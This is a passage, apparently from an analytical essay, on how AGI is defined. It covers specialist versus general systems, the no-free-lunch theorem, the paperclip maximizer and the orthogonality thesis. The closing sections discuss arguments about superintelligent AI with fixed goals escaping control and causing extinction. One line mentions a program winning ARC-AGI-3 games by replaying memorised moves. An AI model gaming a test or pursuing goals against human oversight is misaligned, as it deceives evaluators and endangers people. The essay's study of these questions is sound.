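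*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows the same split by running one claim through several kinds of definition. The claim is that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the results were:

| Kind of definition | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of performance and generality | No |
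| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency of learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers |
| Rejection of "AGI" as a useful category | No yes-or-no verdict |

A single researcher chose the definitions and did the scoring, and newer models might change some of the answers. The differences between the rows will last longer, because the definitions measure different things. A better model could eventually satisfy every definition, but until one does, more benchmark results will not make the two sides agree.

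### What surveys reveal about usage

In surveys, AI researchers usually forecast when machines will reach a milestone that the survey describes, so their answers reveal little about what they mean by AGI. The forecasts do vary greatly with the wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

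The two forecasts are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents may have imagined different obstacles when they thought about whole jobs, or they may have reacted differently to the wording. Either way, a headline that researchers expect "AGI" by a certain year could be wrong by decades if the survey asked about something else.

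Two decades ago, a literature review had already collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, coping with tasks that were absent from training, accepting many kinds of data, surprising people, and having a variety of goals.

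If generality meant variety of goals, a machine with a single final goal, such as the paperclip machine, would by definition not be general, however broad its abilities. None of the leading definitions of AGI uses the word that way, but people who find the idea of a "general" paperclip maximizer contradictory may have this sense in mind.

### The European Union's legal test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of AGI. It defines this as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, companies that release one have had to document how they built it and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties.

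"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission added a numerical threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose this threshold because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations by common estimates, which is above the threshold.

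The guidelines allow for exceptions because the computing power used in training does not measure how many things a model can do. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the figure and produces text, but its range of tasks is too narrow for it to count as general-purpose. Models built only to play chess or video games do not count either.

The Act uses a second figure to assess danger rather than breadth. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test for serious risks and report serious incidents. A model can exceed both figures without matching human beings, and its goals do not affect whether it counts as general-purpose. The law can therefore apply to a model even if researchers disagree about whether it is an AGI.

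### Whether to keep the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- **Bad science:** a vague claim is hard to refute, and researchers can fit almost any result to it afterwards.
- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition looks purely technical although it contains judgements about which abilities matter.
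- **Goal lottery:** money, prestige or luck decides which goals researchers adopt.
- **Generality debt:** developers use a system's flexibility as a reason to postpone decisions about what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** some communities and academic disciplines have no say in setting the goals.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" gives OpenAI's charter as one example of a goal lottery, because the charter reduces scientific and social questions to economic value. Another example is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which is why the paper is somewhat sceptical of ARC-AGI. It recommends replacing one grand goal with several specific ones and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

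Other critics focus more on marketing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, traces the term's revival to companies such as OpenAI, which adopted it in the 2010s and later made it central to their advertising. Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

Disagreement alone is a weak reason to drop a word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that people also disagree about what privacy and fairness are, and that this can be useful because it lets the concepts adapt. They also credit Morris and colleagues with pursuing AGI while being open about the differences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more persuasively that a field needs to know what would count as success before it organises itself around a goal.

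Replacing the term AGI may not help much. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer "superhuman adaptable intelligence", partly because they think specialised systems will outperform general ones. They define it as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important they can do, and to fill in where humans are incapable. Someone still has to decide what is important, so Johnson's question about economic value applies to the new term too.

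Keeping the old term is also defensible, because a vague goal is enough to guide most of the work towards it. A researcher in 2005 could work towards AGI without deciding whether it had to remember last week's conversations or make coffee.

By this reasoning, the vagueness has started to matter now that Brockman, Huang and Chen all think AGI is here or nearly here. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an online essay from 2025, goes further and treats the arguments about the definition as a sign that AGI is close. One commenter replied that people also disagree a lot about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't mean it is about to happen. The same commenter defined AGI as AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy, and saw no reason why other people's disagreements about when AGI will arrive should bring that closer.

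## Whether excelling at one task requires general ability or rules it out

Some people assume that a machine able to beat a world champion must be generally intelligent. Others assume that the best performer at any task will be a specialist, so a machine that excels at one thing will be worse at everything else. The history of computer chess is a good test of the first assumption. People usually support the second with a theorem about search.

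### What chess turned out to need

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether any chess program could ever beat everyone. He guessed that only "programs of general intelligence" could do it, and that they would be as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

*On the Measure of Intelligence* quotes Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who pointed to psychological evidence that chess players use reasoning, search, perception and memory. Researchers assumed that a chess program would need the same abilities, which was reasonable at the time. But the evidence showed only that general abilities are enough to play chess, and something much simpler might also be enough.

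Deep Blue proved that a program could excel at chess without general ability. Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play* that the program followed a design Alan Turing proposed in a 1952 paper. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each position. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Deep Blue could search up to 330 million positions per second, and its evaluation combined about 8,000 features specific to chess, such as whether a player still had both bishops. An earlier version lost 4–2 to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, and Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

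After the first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", but thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them.

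A year later that was no longer enough. Davis had allowed for this, and argued that a reasoner capable of abstraction would still be far more creative and adaptable than one without it. He is probably right, but his claim is about the general value of abstraction, while Hofstadter's prediction was about what chess requires.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) recalls that nearly all commentators concluded from Deep Blue's win that chess doesn't need intelligence after all. The paper calls this moving the goalposts. The AI community then adopted Go as its next major test. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, 4–1. Experts had expected that to take at least another ten years.

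The complaint about goalposts is only partly fair, because Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could win at chess, which made a win weaker evidence of generality. Suppose that one in ten of the machines we test is general, and that every general machine would pass the test. A pass would prove generality if no narrow machine could pass, but it would raise the probability of generality only from 10% to about 18% if half of the narrow machines could. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that few, if any, narrow machines could win at chess.

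### AI-complete tasks

Researchers call a task *AI-complete* if they expect only a general intelligence to master it. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems in computer science where a fast solution to any one would give a fast solution to all the others. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defined AI-complete problems as those whose solution presupposes human-level AI. Its examples were seeing and using language as well as a human does.

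In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, gave the idea a formal definition. He imagines a "Human Oracle" that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- The oracle can solve it.
- A fast procedure can turn every other problem that the oracle can solve into a case of this one.

Yampolskiy argues that Turing's imitation game requires general ability, because the judge can pose any problem as a question. Chess does not, because a starting position on a standard board can hold only about 148 bits of information, enough to spell out a question of about 31 letters.

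A single task can require general intelligence, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because what we call one task may include many. The imitation game includes translation, arithmetic, legal advice and anything else the judge thinks to ask about.

The argument also has a gap, because it works only if the judge insists on correct answers. The oracle combines the abilities of all human minds, but a machine in the imitation game only has to pass for one person. If the judge asks for a proof of a hard theorem, the machine can answer "I have no idea", as a person might. So it could pass without being able to solve every problem that some human can solve.

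Several tasks on the early lists later turned out to have narrow solutions, at least in restricted versions. A program can recognise a fixed set of objects in photographs, or translate routine documents, without being able to do anything else. The open-ended versions are harder to do without general ability, because a translator may need to understand texts as different as contracts, jokes and recipes.

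Predicting the next word of a text, the basic training task for language models, is probably the best example of a single task that rewards breadth. The next word might complete a proof, a diagnosis or a line of dialogue, so almost any knowledge can improve the prediction. But a model can make many good predictions from shallow patterns, so good average performance doesn't guarantee breadth.

Success at a task is sound evidence of generality only if the task is very hard to do without general ability. The task's cases should come from many fields, so that one clever method can't handle them all. Developers shouldn't see the cases in advance, or they may do the thinking themselves. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives the example of an engineer who solves an IQ test problem and writes the solution as a program, where the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Limits on practice and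 computing time help rule out brute force.

Stanford's General Game Playing competition meets some of these conditions, because it judges programs on several games they have not seen before. A program that does well there is more general than Deep Blue, but may still be useless at anything that isn't a game. Even a well-designed test can fail later, because someone may find an unforeseen shortcut.

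### The no-free-lunch theorem

The second assumption, that excellence at one task rules out breadth, often rests on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for good values of an unknown function *f* by trying one point at a time and never trying the same point twice. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂, and any sequence of values y found in the first m tries:

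Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

If we weight every possible function equally, all search methods do equally well on average. The theorem assumes that the numbers of points and values are finite, and that a method's performance depends only on the values it finds.

We can check the smallest interesting case by hand. Suppose there are two points, A and B, and that each has a value of 0 or 1. That gives four possible functions. A searcher who wants to find a 1 can try A first or B first:

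| Value at A | Value at B | Trying A first | Trying B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never finds a 1 | Never finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Finds it on the second try | Finds it on the first try |
| 1 | 0 | Finds it on the first try | Finds it on the second try |
| 1 | 1 | Finds it on the first try | Finds it on the first try |

Searching in either order finds a 1 on the first try for two of the four functions, on the second try for another, and never for the last. No strategy can do better, because only one point remains after the first try. Choosing the first point at random mixes the two orders, so it gives the same average.

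The same thing happens in larger cases because, among all possible functions, the values a searcher has seen give it no information about the rest. If A turns out to be 1, for example, B is 0 in half of the remaining functions and 1 in the other half.

The result changes when the functions have something in common. Suppose B is never better than A, which removes the second row of the table. Trying A first now finds a 1 immediately for two of the three remaining functions, while trying B first does so for only one. A searcher who knows or can learn this pattern has an advantage.

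Real problems have a great deal of structure, which nearly all possible functions lack. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them can be described in 100 bits or less. An average over all the rules therefore almost entirely reflects rules that look like random noise, which nobody needs a machine to be good at.

The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because specialists, generalists and blind guessing all do equally well when averaged over all possible functions. A specialist does better only on the problems it suits, and a generalist can do better on a wide range of problems that share some structure. Universal intelligence avoids the theorem by giving simple environments more weight.

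*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) finds a similar gap in a proof that learning to behave like a human from data is computationally intractable. The proof treats the distribution of situations and behaviours as arbitrary, but actual human behaviour has a particular structure. The paper adds that the gap is hard to repair because nobody has a rigorous mathematical definition of human behaviour.

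The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a claim of generality has to specify a range of problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) develops this into a definition, in which a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, and a budget of resources. A small change in the mix of tasks can therefore change whether a system counts as general. For example, if the system has to succeed on 95% of tasks, it qualifies when it fails on 4%, but no longer qualifies if the tasks it fails become slightly more common and make up 6% of the total.

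### The case for specialization

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the fullest recent argument that specialized systems will outperform general ones. Some of its premises are stronger than others.

They start from the fact that resources are finite. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. This is correct if the tasks have nothing in common. If they do, some of the work counts towards all of them. Suppose each task requires S units of shared learning, such as understanding language, and c units of its own. The costs for N tasks are:

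N specialists: N × (S + c)

one generalist: S + N × c

If S is 90, c is 10 and there are ten tasks, ten specialists use 1,000 units of resources and one generalist uses 190. A specialist is still the better choice for anyone who needs only one of the tasks, because it uses only 100. The argument from finite resources therefore rules out competence at an unlimited number of unrelated tasks, but not competence at everything people do.

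Goldfeder and colleagues' next premise is that training a network on one task can make it worse at another, because the tasks compete for the same capacity or push the network's settings in opposite directions. Researchers call this *negative transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can also help when the tasks share structure. They point out that some large models now send each input through only a few of their many sub-networks, and interpret this as specialization inside an apparently general system.

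That seems a fair description, but it doesn't count against generality. A company with separate legal and engineering departments can still do both kinds of work. The divisions inside these models also don't always match human subjects. Mixtral's developers found no obvious link between a text's topic and which of the language model's sub-networks handled it.

Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their example of a successful specialist. It made dramatic progress by targeting one scientific problem, and they doubt that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would predict those structures as well. They accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods relying on more computing power tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a subject. But they argue that future protein systems will still benefit from specializing in proteins, even if they may need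 less built-in knowledge of them.

Laundry is a convenient example for this argument because it has little to do with proteins. AlphaFold's development suggests that related subjects can help one another. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins alone and how they combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than leading specialised tools for several of these combinations. It was still limited to molecular structure, though it covered more of that subject than the tools it outperformed.

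Another premise is that planning is computationally hard. Even simple formal planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, so Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason to expect broad planning ability to take little computation. But problems that are intractable in the worst case can often be solved well in ordinary cases. For example, finding the shortest route through many stops is very hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day.

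Finally, they argue that humans are specialists too. Evolution tends to favour organisms that suit their surroundings over ones that are fairly good everywhere. Chess is much easier than walking for computers, but we find walking easy and chess hard because our ancestors' survival depended on walking and not on chess. Other animals can do things that we can't, such as navigating by echoes.

They conclude, however, that none of this makes generality "bad", and they recommend building strong specialists and combining them where necessary. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" they want would need more breadth than many definitions of AGI require. AlphaFold is a poor example of this because it can't learn other tasks.

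LeCun made a related point in 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his view that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, rather than having accumulated knowledge or skills. By that standard, AlphaFold is extremely useful but not intelligent.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had made the argument more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that human generality is "simply an illusion". He also said that "We suck" at chess because people don't have enough memory to search many lines of play at once.

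Hassabis replied in December that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problems it learns from. He considers a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, and he thinks human brains and today's large AI models approximately meet this standard.

Hassabis also answered the point about chess. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, he said, but it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

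Goldfeder and colleagues judge brains by the problems they can handle in practice, which are a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also think it is far from obvious that brains meet Hassabis's standard even in theory.

Neither standard helps much in deciding which systems are general. Hassabis's depends heavily on what "learn" means. Any ordinary computer, even one that runs only Stockfish, can *compute* whatever is computable if it has enough time and memory, so the more useful question is how much a system can learn with the resources it has. LeCun's standard, by contrast, is too demanding. Every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, so by this measure a person is no more general than a chess program.

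The invention of the Boeing 747 is better evidence than either theoretical argument because it shows that human abilities extend far beyond the problems our ancestors faced, as we would expect if many problems share enough structure for the same abilities to be useful. It doesn't show that human abilities are unlimited, and Hassabis didn't claim they are.

### Comparing specialists with generalists

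AlphaZero shows that one learning method can produce several excellent specialists. The algorithm and network design were the same for chess, shogi and Go, but each game had its own trained network. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won about 91% of its games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, and 61% against an earlier DeepMind program that played only Go.

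So a general method beat programs that experts designed for a single game. Plaat describes the history of game-playing AI as a move from specific methods towards somewhat more general ones. But the experiment did not test whether one network could play all three games equally well.

DeepMind tried something closer to that with Gato in 2022. A single network with the same weights played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. That is respectable for such a range of tasks, but far below the superhuman results of AlphaZero's separate networks.

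Competitive programming provides a more direct comparison, which OpenAI published in February 2025. The company took o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, and gave it further training in programming. It also added a hand-designed procedure for contests, in which the model wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem and the procedure tested, grouped and ranked them. OpenAI called the result o1-ioi, after the International Olympiad in Informatics. The later model o3 had no such procedure. These were their ratings in simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming website:

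| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with its extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full contest procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The Olympiad results were similar. In 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points under contest conditions, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the usual 50, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. o3 later scored about 396 on the same problems within the usual limit. It had also learned to write a slow but simple solution and use it to check the faster one, similar to the testing that engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

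The figures support both sides. Specialising o1 helped a great deal, raising its rating by 541 points, but o3, the next general model, then outperformed the specialised o1. However, o3 also had much more training, and OpenAI did not report results for a contest-tuned version of it. The comparison shows that progress in general models can outweigh specialisation, but it does not show that breadth itself improved o3's programming.

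In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) proposed the term "specialized generalist" for an AI that beats at least 90% of human experts in one field and is at least as capable as an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. They thought medical language models were close to meeting this definition. If we treat Codeforces competitors as experts, o3 seems to meet it.

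In mathematics, too, general models have outscored earlier specialised systems. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a general reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 on that year's problems. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

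Google had prepared Gemini for the contest with a collection of good solutions and some general hints, so it was somewhat specialized. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed the much harder FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026, is also a general model.

Chess still favors specialized systems. In an August 2025 tournament for general language models, o3 won every match, but Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at about 1200. That is far below a competent club player, while Stockfish, a specialized chess engine, is far stronger than Carlsen. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with the same basic design as a language model only on chess, and it reached grandmaster level, so the type of network is not what holds general models back.

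The leading systems for predicting protein structure are also specialised. They learn from databases of known structures and related genetic sequences, and their designs suit molecular geometry. A general model can discuss a protein or run AlphaFold, but that is different from making an equally accurate prediction itself.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, offer one explanation for this uneven pattern. They think language models reason deeply only in subjects that already have precise concepts and rules, such as mathematics and programming. For other subjects, they recommend small specialist models trained on material built from explicit maps of each subject's concepts. They expect these models to use far less energy.

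Their explanation fits the success of general models in mathematics and programming, but chess also has precise rules, and general models have been weak at it. A simpler explanation is that developers put a lot of effort into mathematics and programming, which have plenty of text to learn from and answers that are often easy to check. They have less reason to train general models in chess because anyone can download the chess engine Stockfish.

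### Whether narrow skills need broad training

A system may need broad training to become good at a narrow task, even if it never uses the other skills it learns. That would make specialists and generalists harder to separate, and these comparisons don't account for it.

Eric Michaud and two colleagues tested this in 2025 with an artificial problem. A network receives a string of bits and has to decide whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions matter. Some tasks combined simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues found that networks could struggle to learn a combined task from examples of that task alone, but learned it much faster when they also trained on the simpler tasks.

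Odd-or-even problems are especially hard to learn in one step because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows 11 of the 12 relevant bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. If a learner had to find the relevant positions in a 100-bit string by trial and error, there would be about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 positions but only 161,700 ways to choose three, so it would be far easier to learn four three-bit tasks and then combine them.

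Many real skills build on simpler ones in a similar way, though it's unclear how often the effect is this strong. Excelling at one task doesn't always require training on others, since AlphaZero became superhuman at a game by training only on that game. Self-play may still have taught it simpler skills first, because its opponent started as a beginner and improved along with it.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract narrow models from broad ones by removing the parts that a chosen skill didn't need. This was difficult because a skill is often spread across several parts of a network. But removing parts and then retraining could work better than training a small model to imitate the large one. If these results apply widely, building a general system first may sometimes be the practical way to get a strong narrow one.

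### Exclusion, cost and trend

"Specialists beat generalists" can mean that a system can't logically be both excellent at one task and broad, that breadth reduces performance on that task, or that specialists happen to be ahead now.

Excelling at one task does not logically rule out competence at others. A system could combine the best programs for chess and nine other games with a simple switch that recognises which game is being played. It would be as good at chess as the best chess program, and it would also play the other nine games. This is a crude kind of breadth and would not make the system an AGI.

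The claim that breadth reduces performance on a single task is partly true by definition. Among all possible systems within given limits on memory, training and computing time, the best chess player must be at least as good as the best one that can also practise law, because those that can do both are a subset of all the systems. So within fixed limits, requiring breadth can never raise the highest achievable score on a single task.

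However, the difference could be zero, since the best chess system within the budget might also be good at law. The argument also doesn't provide a way to find the best system. If broad training makes a skill easier to learn, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, developers may get better results from a general system than from any specialist they know how to build. When tasks do compete, the loss in performance could be large for a small model and negligible for a big one.

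Whether general or specialised systems perform better depends on the field and the current state of technology. General models have overtaken earlier specialised systems in contest programming and Olympiad mathematics, while specialised systems still lead in chess and protein structure prediction. These rankings could change, since a new general model could learn to play excellent chess and a new specialised system could retake the lead in mathematics.

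Superb skill at making paperclips would therefore not by itself show that the paperclip machine was general, just as skill at chess did not show that Deep Blue was. Nor would it be a reason to think the machine was narrow. Success would be much better evidence of breadth if the job included negotiating contracts, designing factories and coping with unexpected laws, because those tasks draw on many different abilities.

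### Generalists that call specialists as tools

A general model doesn't have to play chess well if it can use a chess engine such as Stockfish. Belova and colleagues propose building whole systems this way. For example, a small general model would divide a question about a new drug into legal and biochemical parts, send each to a specialist model, and combine the answers. They think adding more specialists could bring such a "society" ever closer to the breadth of AGI, even though no single model covers every subject.

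Whether the chess skill belongs to the general model depends on what we want to know. If we want to predict what a product can do, we should count its tools, as researchers do when they test whole systems. The model's unaided performance is more informative about how well it would cope with a task that none of its tools fits.

Majumdar's definition can handle both cases because it includes tool calls in the resource budget, along with time, memory and computing power. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks on its own and at 90 with a library of specialist programs. Both figures are correct because they are for different budgets. If we add 100 tasks that the library doesn't cover and that are about as hard for the assistant as the first 100, we should expect it to succeed at around 60 of them.

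It also matters who built the tools. If a programmer connects Stockfish to a chatbot, the chatbot has to recognise a chess position and pass it on, but other people made the strong player. If the chatbot writes a good chess engine itself, it has done what Deep Blue's engineers did. The engine would still be narrow, but writing it would be evidence of the chatbot's own ability. It would be stronger evidence of generality if the chatbot could also build tools for other tasks that its developers had not anticipated.

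## Whether a machine with one fixed goal can be generally intelligent

A system that excels at one task can still be good at many others. But some critics of the paperclip machine think a general intelligence would question an aim as pointless as making paperclips. They conclude that a machine that never gives up that aim can't be general, whatever skills it has.

### The argument that a paperclip maximizer must be narrow

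The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* imagines putting each algorithm that can run on finite hardware in its own robot body on a simulated Earth, then choosing the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. The post concludes that the chosen algorithm would probably be a set of special-purpose systems rather than an AGI, with each system very good at something like building factories or making copies of itself.

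The main reason is that the winner would never question or replace its goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. According to the post, doubt and self-reflection are basic to intelligence. The post also argues that the machine would be bad at ethics, unaware of its own ignorance of the subject, and unable to combine ideas in ways that cast doubt on paperclips. A designer might get around any one of these limits, for example by blocking only doubts about the goal. But according to the post, blocking so many thoughts would probably make the system narrow.

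The contest to make paperclips on a whole simulated Earth gives us little reason to expect a winner without general intelligence. In the discussion under the post, its author argues that robots with general intelligence would usually beat an army of special-purpose robots, because creativity and a grasp of the big picture help in ways nobody can foresee. Those abilities should also help a machine make paperclips, so the contest should select an algorithm that has them.

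A narrow algorithm could win if the simulation ran the same way every time. It could replay a memorised list of movements, as one program did in the public ARC-AGI-3 games. That would be a flaw in the test and unrelated to the paperclip goal, because the same method could win an equally predictable contest to produce the most human happiness.

The post also calls the machine incoherent because its goal clashes with most ethical thinking. But people are not inconsistent when they break a principle they never accepted, and a machine with one final goal has no other final goal that could conflict with it.

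In the main reply, one commenter said that most people use "AGI" for an AI that can solve many problems in many environments, with roughly human breadth and competence. Some AIs that can't question their final goals would fit that description. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing optimization in AI systems, likewise calls AGI "a capability claim" on most working definitions, meaning that the term doesn't specify the system's goals. It uses a separate word, "wisdom", for asking whether a goal is worth pursuing.

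This matches the definitions and tests in the earlier sections. Doubting a final goal earns no credit in any of them, and only the phrase "autonomous self-control" in Goertzel and Pennachin's book might require it. A stricter definition might exclude the paperclip machine from AGI, but it wouldn't change the machine's ability to outwit suppliers, engineers and lawyers.

### Being unable to question a goal and having no reason to change it

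The post treats questioning a goal as the same as abandoning it. The contest eliminates algorithms that abandon paperclips, but an algorithm that questioned its goal for a minute and then went back to making paperclips would lose only a minute.

Suppose someone offers a father a pill that would make him stop loving his children and become a contented stamp collector. He can understand the offer and may even agree that his life would be easier. He can reflect on the choice and still refuse, because he judges the pill by what he cares about now.

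In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung applies the same distinction to AI. A superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goal, but it might have no motive to change it. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, adopting a new goal would usually result in fewer paperclips. It could also know exactly what morality requires without caring about it.

A machine that couldn't think about the value of paperclips would be worse at making them. It couldn't persuade a planning committee without anticipating the objection that the world already has enough paperclips, or predict a strike without understanding why people find some work meaningless. So a highly capable maximizer would need to understand the case against its own goal well, if only to answer it.

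A defender of the post could reply that we are only really questioning a goal if we might change it as a result. That is a reasonable use of "questioning", but it adds a requirement about how the machine responds to its conclusions. The claim that every general intelligence meets this requirement needs a separate argument.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the opposing view its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to his orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal.

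Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes the thesis easy to believe, because the same skill can serve different ends. A route planner works equally well for someone driving to a hospital and someone driving to rob a bank. Bostrom also warns against relying on our sense of what a clever mind would want, because all the clever minds we know are human, and human minds are probably a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

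A critic might reply that intelligence brings true beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, and that these would change what the agent wants. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone without some desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom does not depend on him, however, and suggests other ways in which the thesis could be true:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend.
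- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs.
- A powerful optimizer might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be brilliant at planning.

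This makes the thesis easier to defend but limits what we can conclude from it. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about planning and still insist that *general* intelligence includes whatever Parfit's man lacks.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple it, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His argument for the remaining goals starts with AIXI, the top scorer under Legg and Hutter's formula, which pursues whatever reward we give it. Nobody could build AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking something like it to design a physically possible machine that pursues a given goal as well as any machine can. That machine would be a highly intelligent agent with that goal.

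Armstrong then argues that a critic who thinks no efficient machine could pursue paperclips must also believe that a highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and enormous resources. The critic must also believe that a society that set out to make paperclips itself would fail. Both claims are hard to accept. People have organised whole economies around war, and organising one around making paperclips should be easier.

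No agent is more intelligent than AIXI by Legg and Hutter's definition. But AIXI cannot revise its reward, so a critic who thinks general intelligence includes revising goals will say that AIXI is not generally intelligent.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". They object to its use in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction, which they reconstruct like this:

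1. There is a realistic chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The second is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a goal that someone else has set. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" don't show that there are no dark feathers.

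In their view, treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence would not repair the argument, because the thesis would then hold only for that part. The rest of general intelligence might still restrict an agent's goals.

So the argument must use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If that sense is general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise, because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

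If we choose instrumental intelligence instead, they doubt the first premise. Game-playing programs are already superhuman at finding means to a given end, but they threaten nobody because they can't process anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to widen its *frame*, the range of things it treats as relevant, as Omohundro's chess machine does when it looks for electricity.

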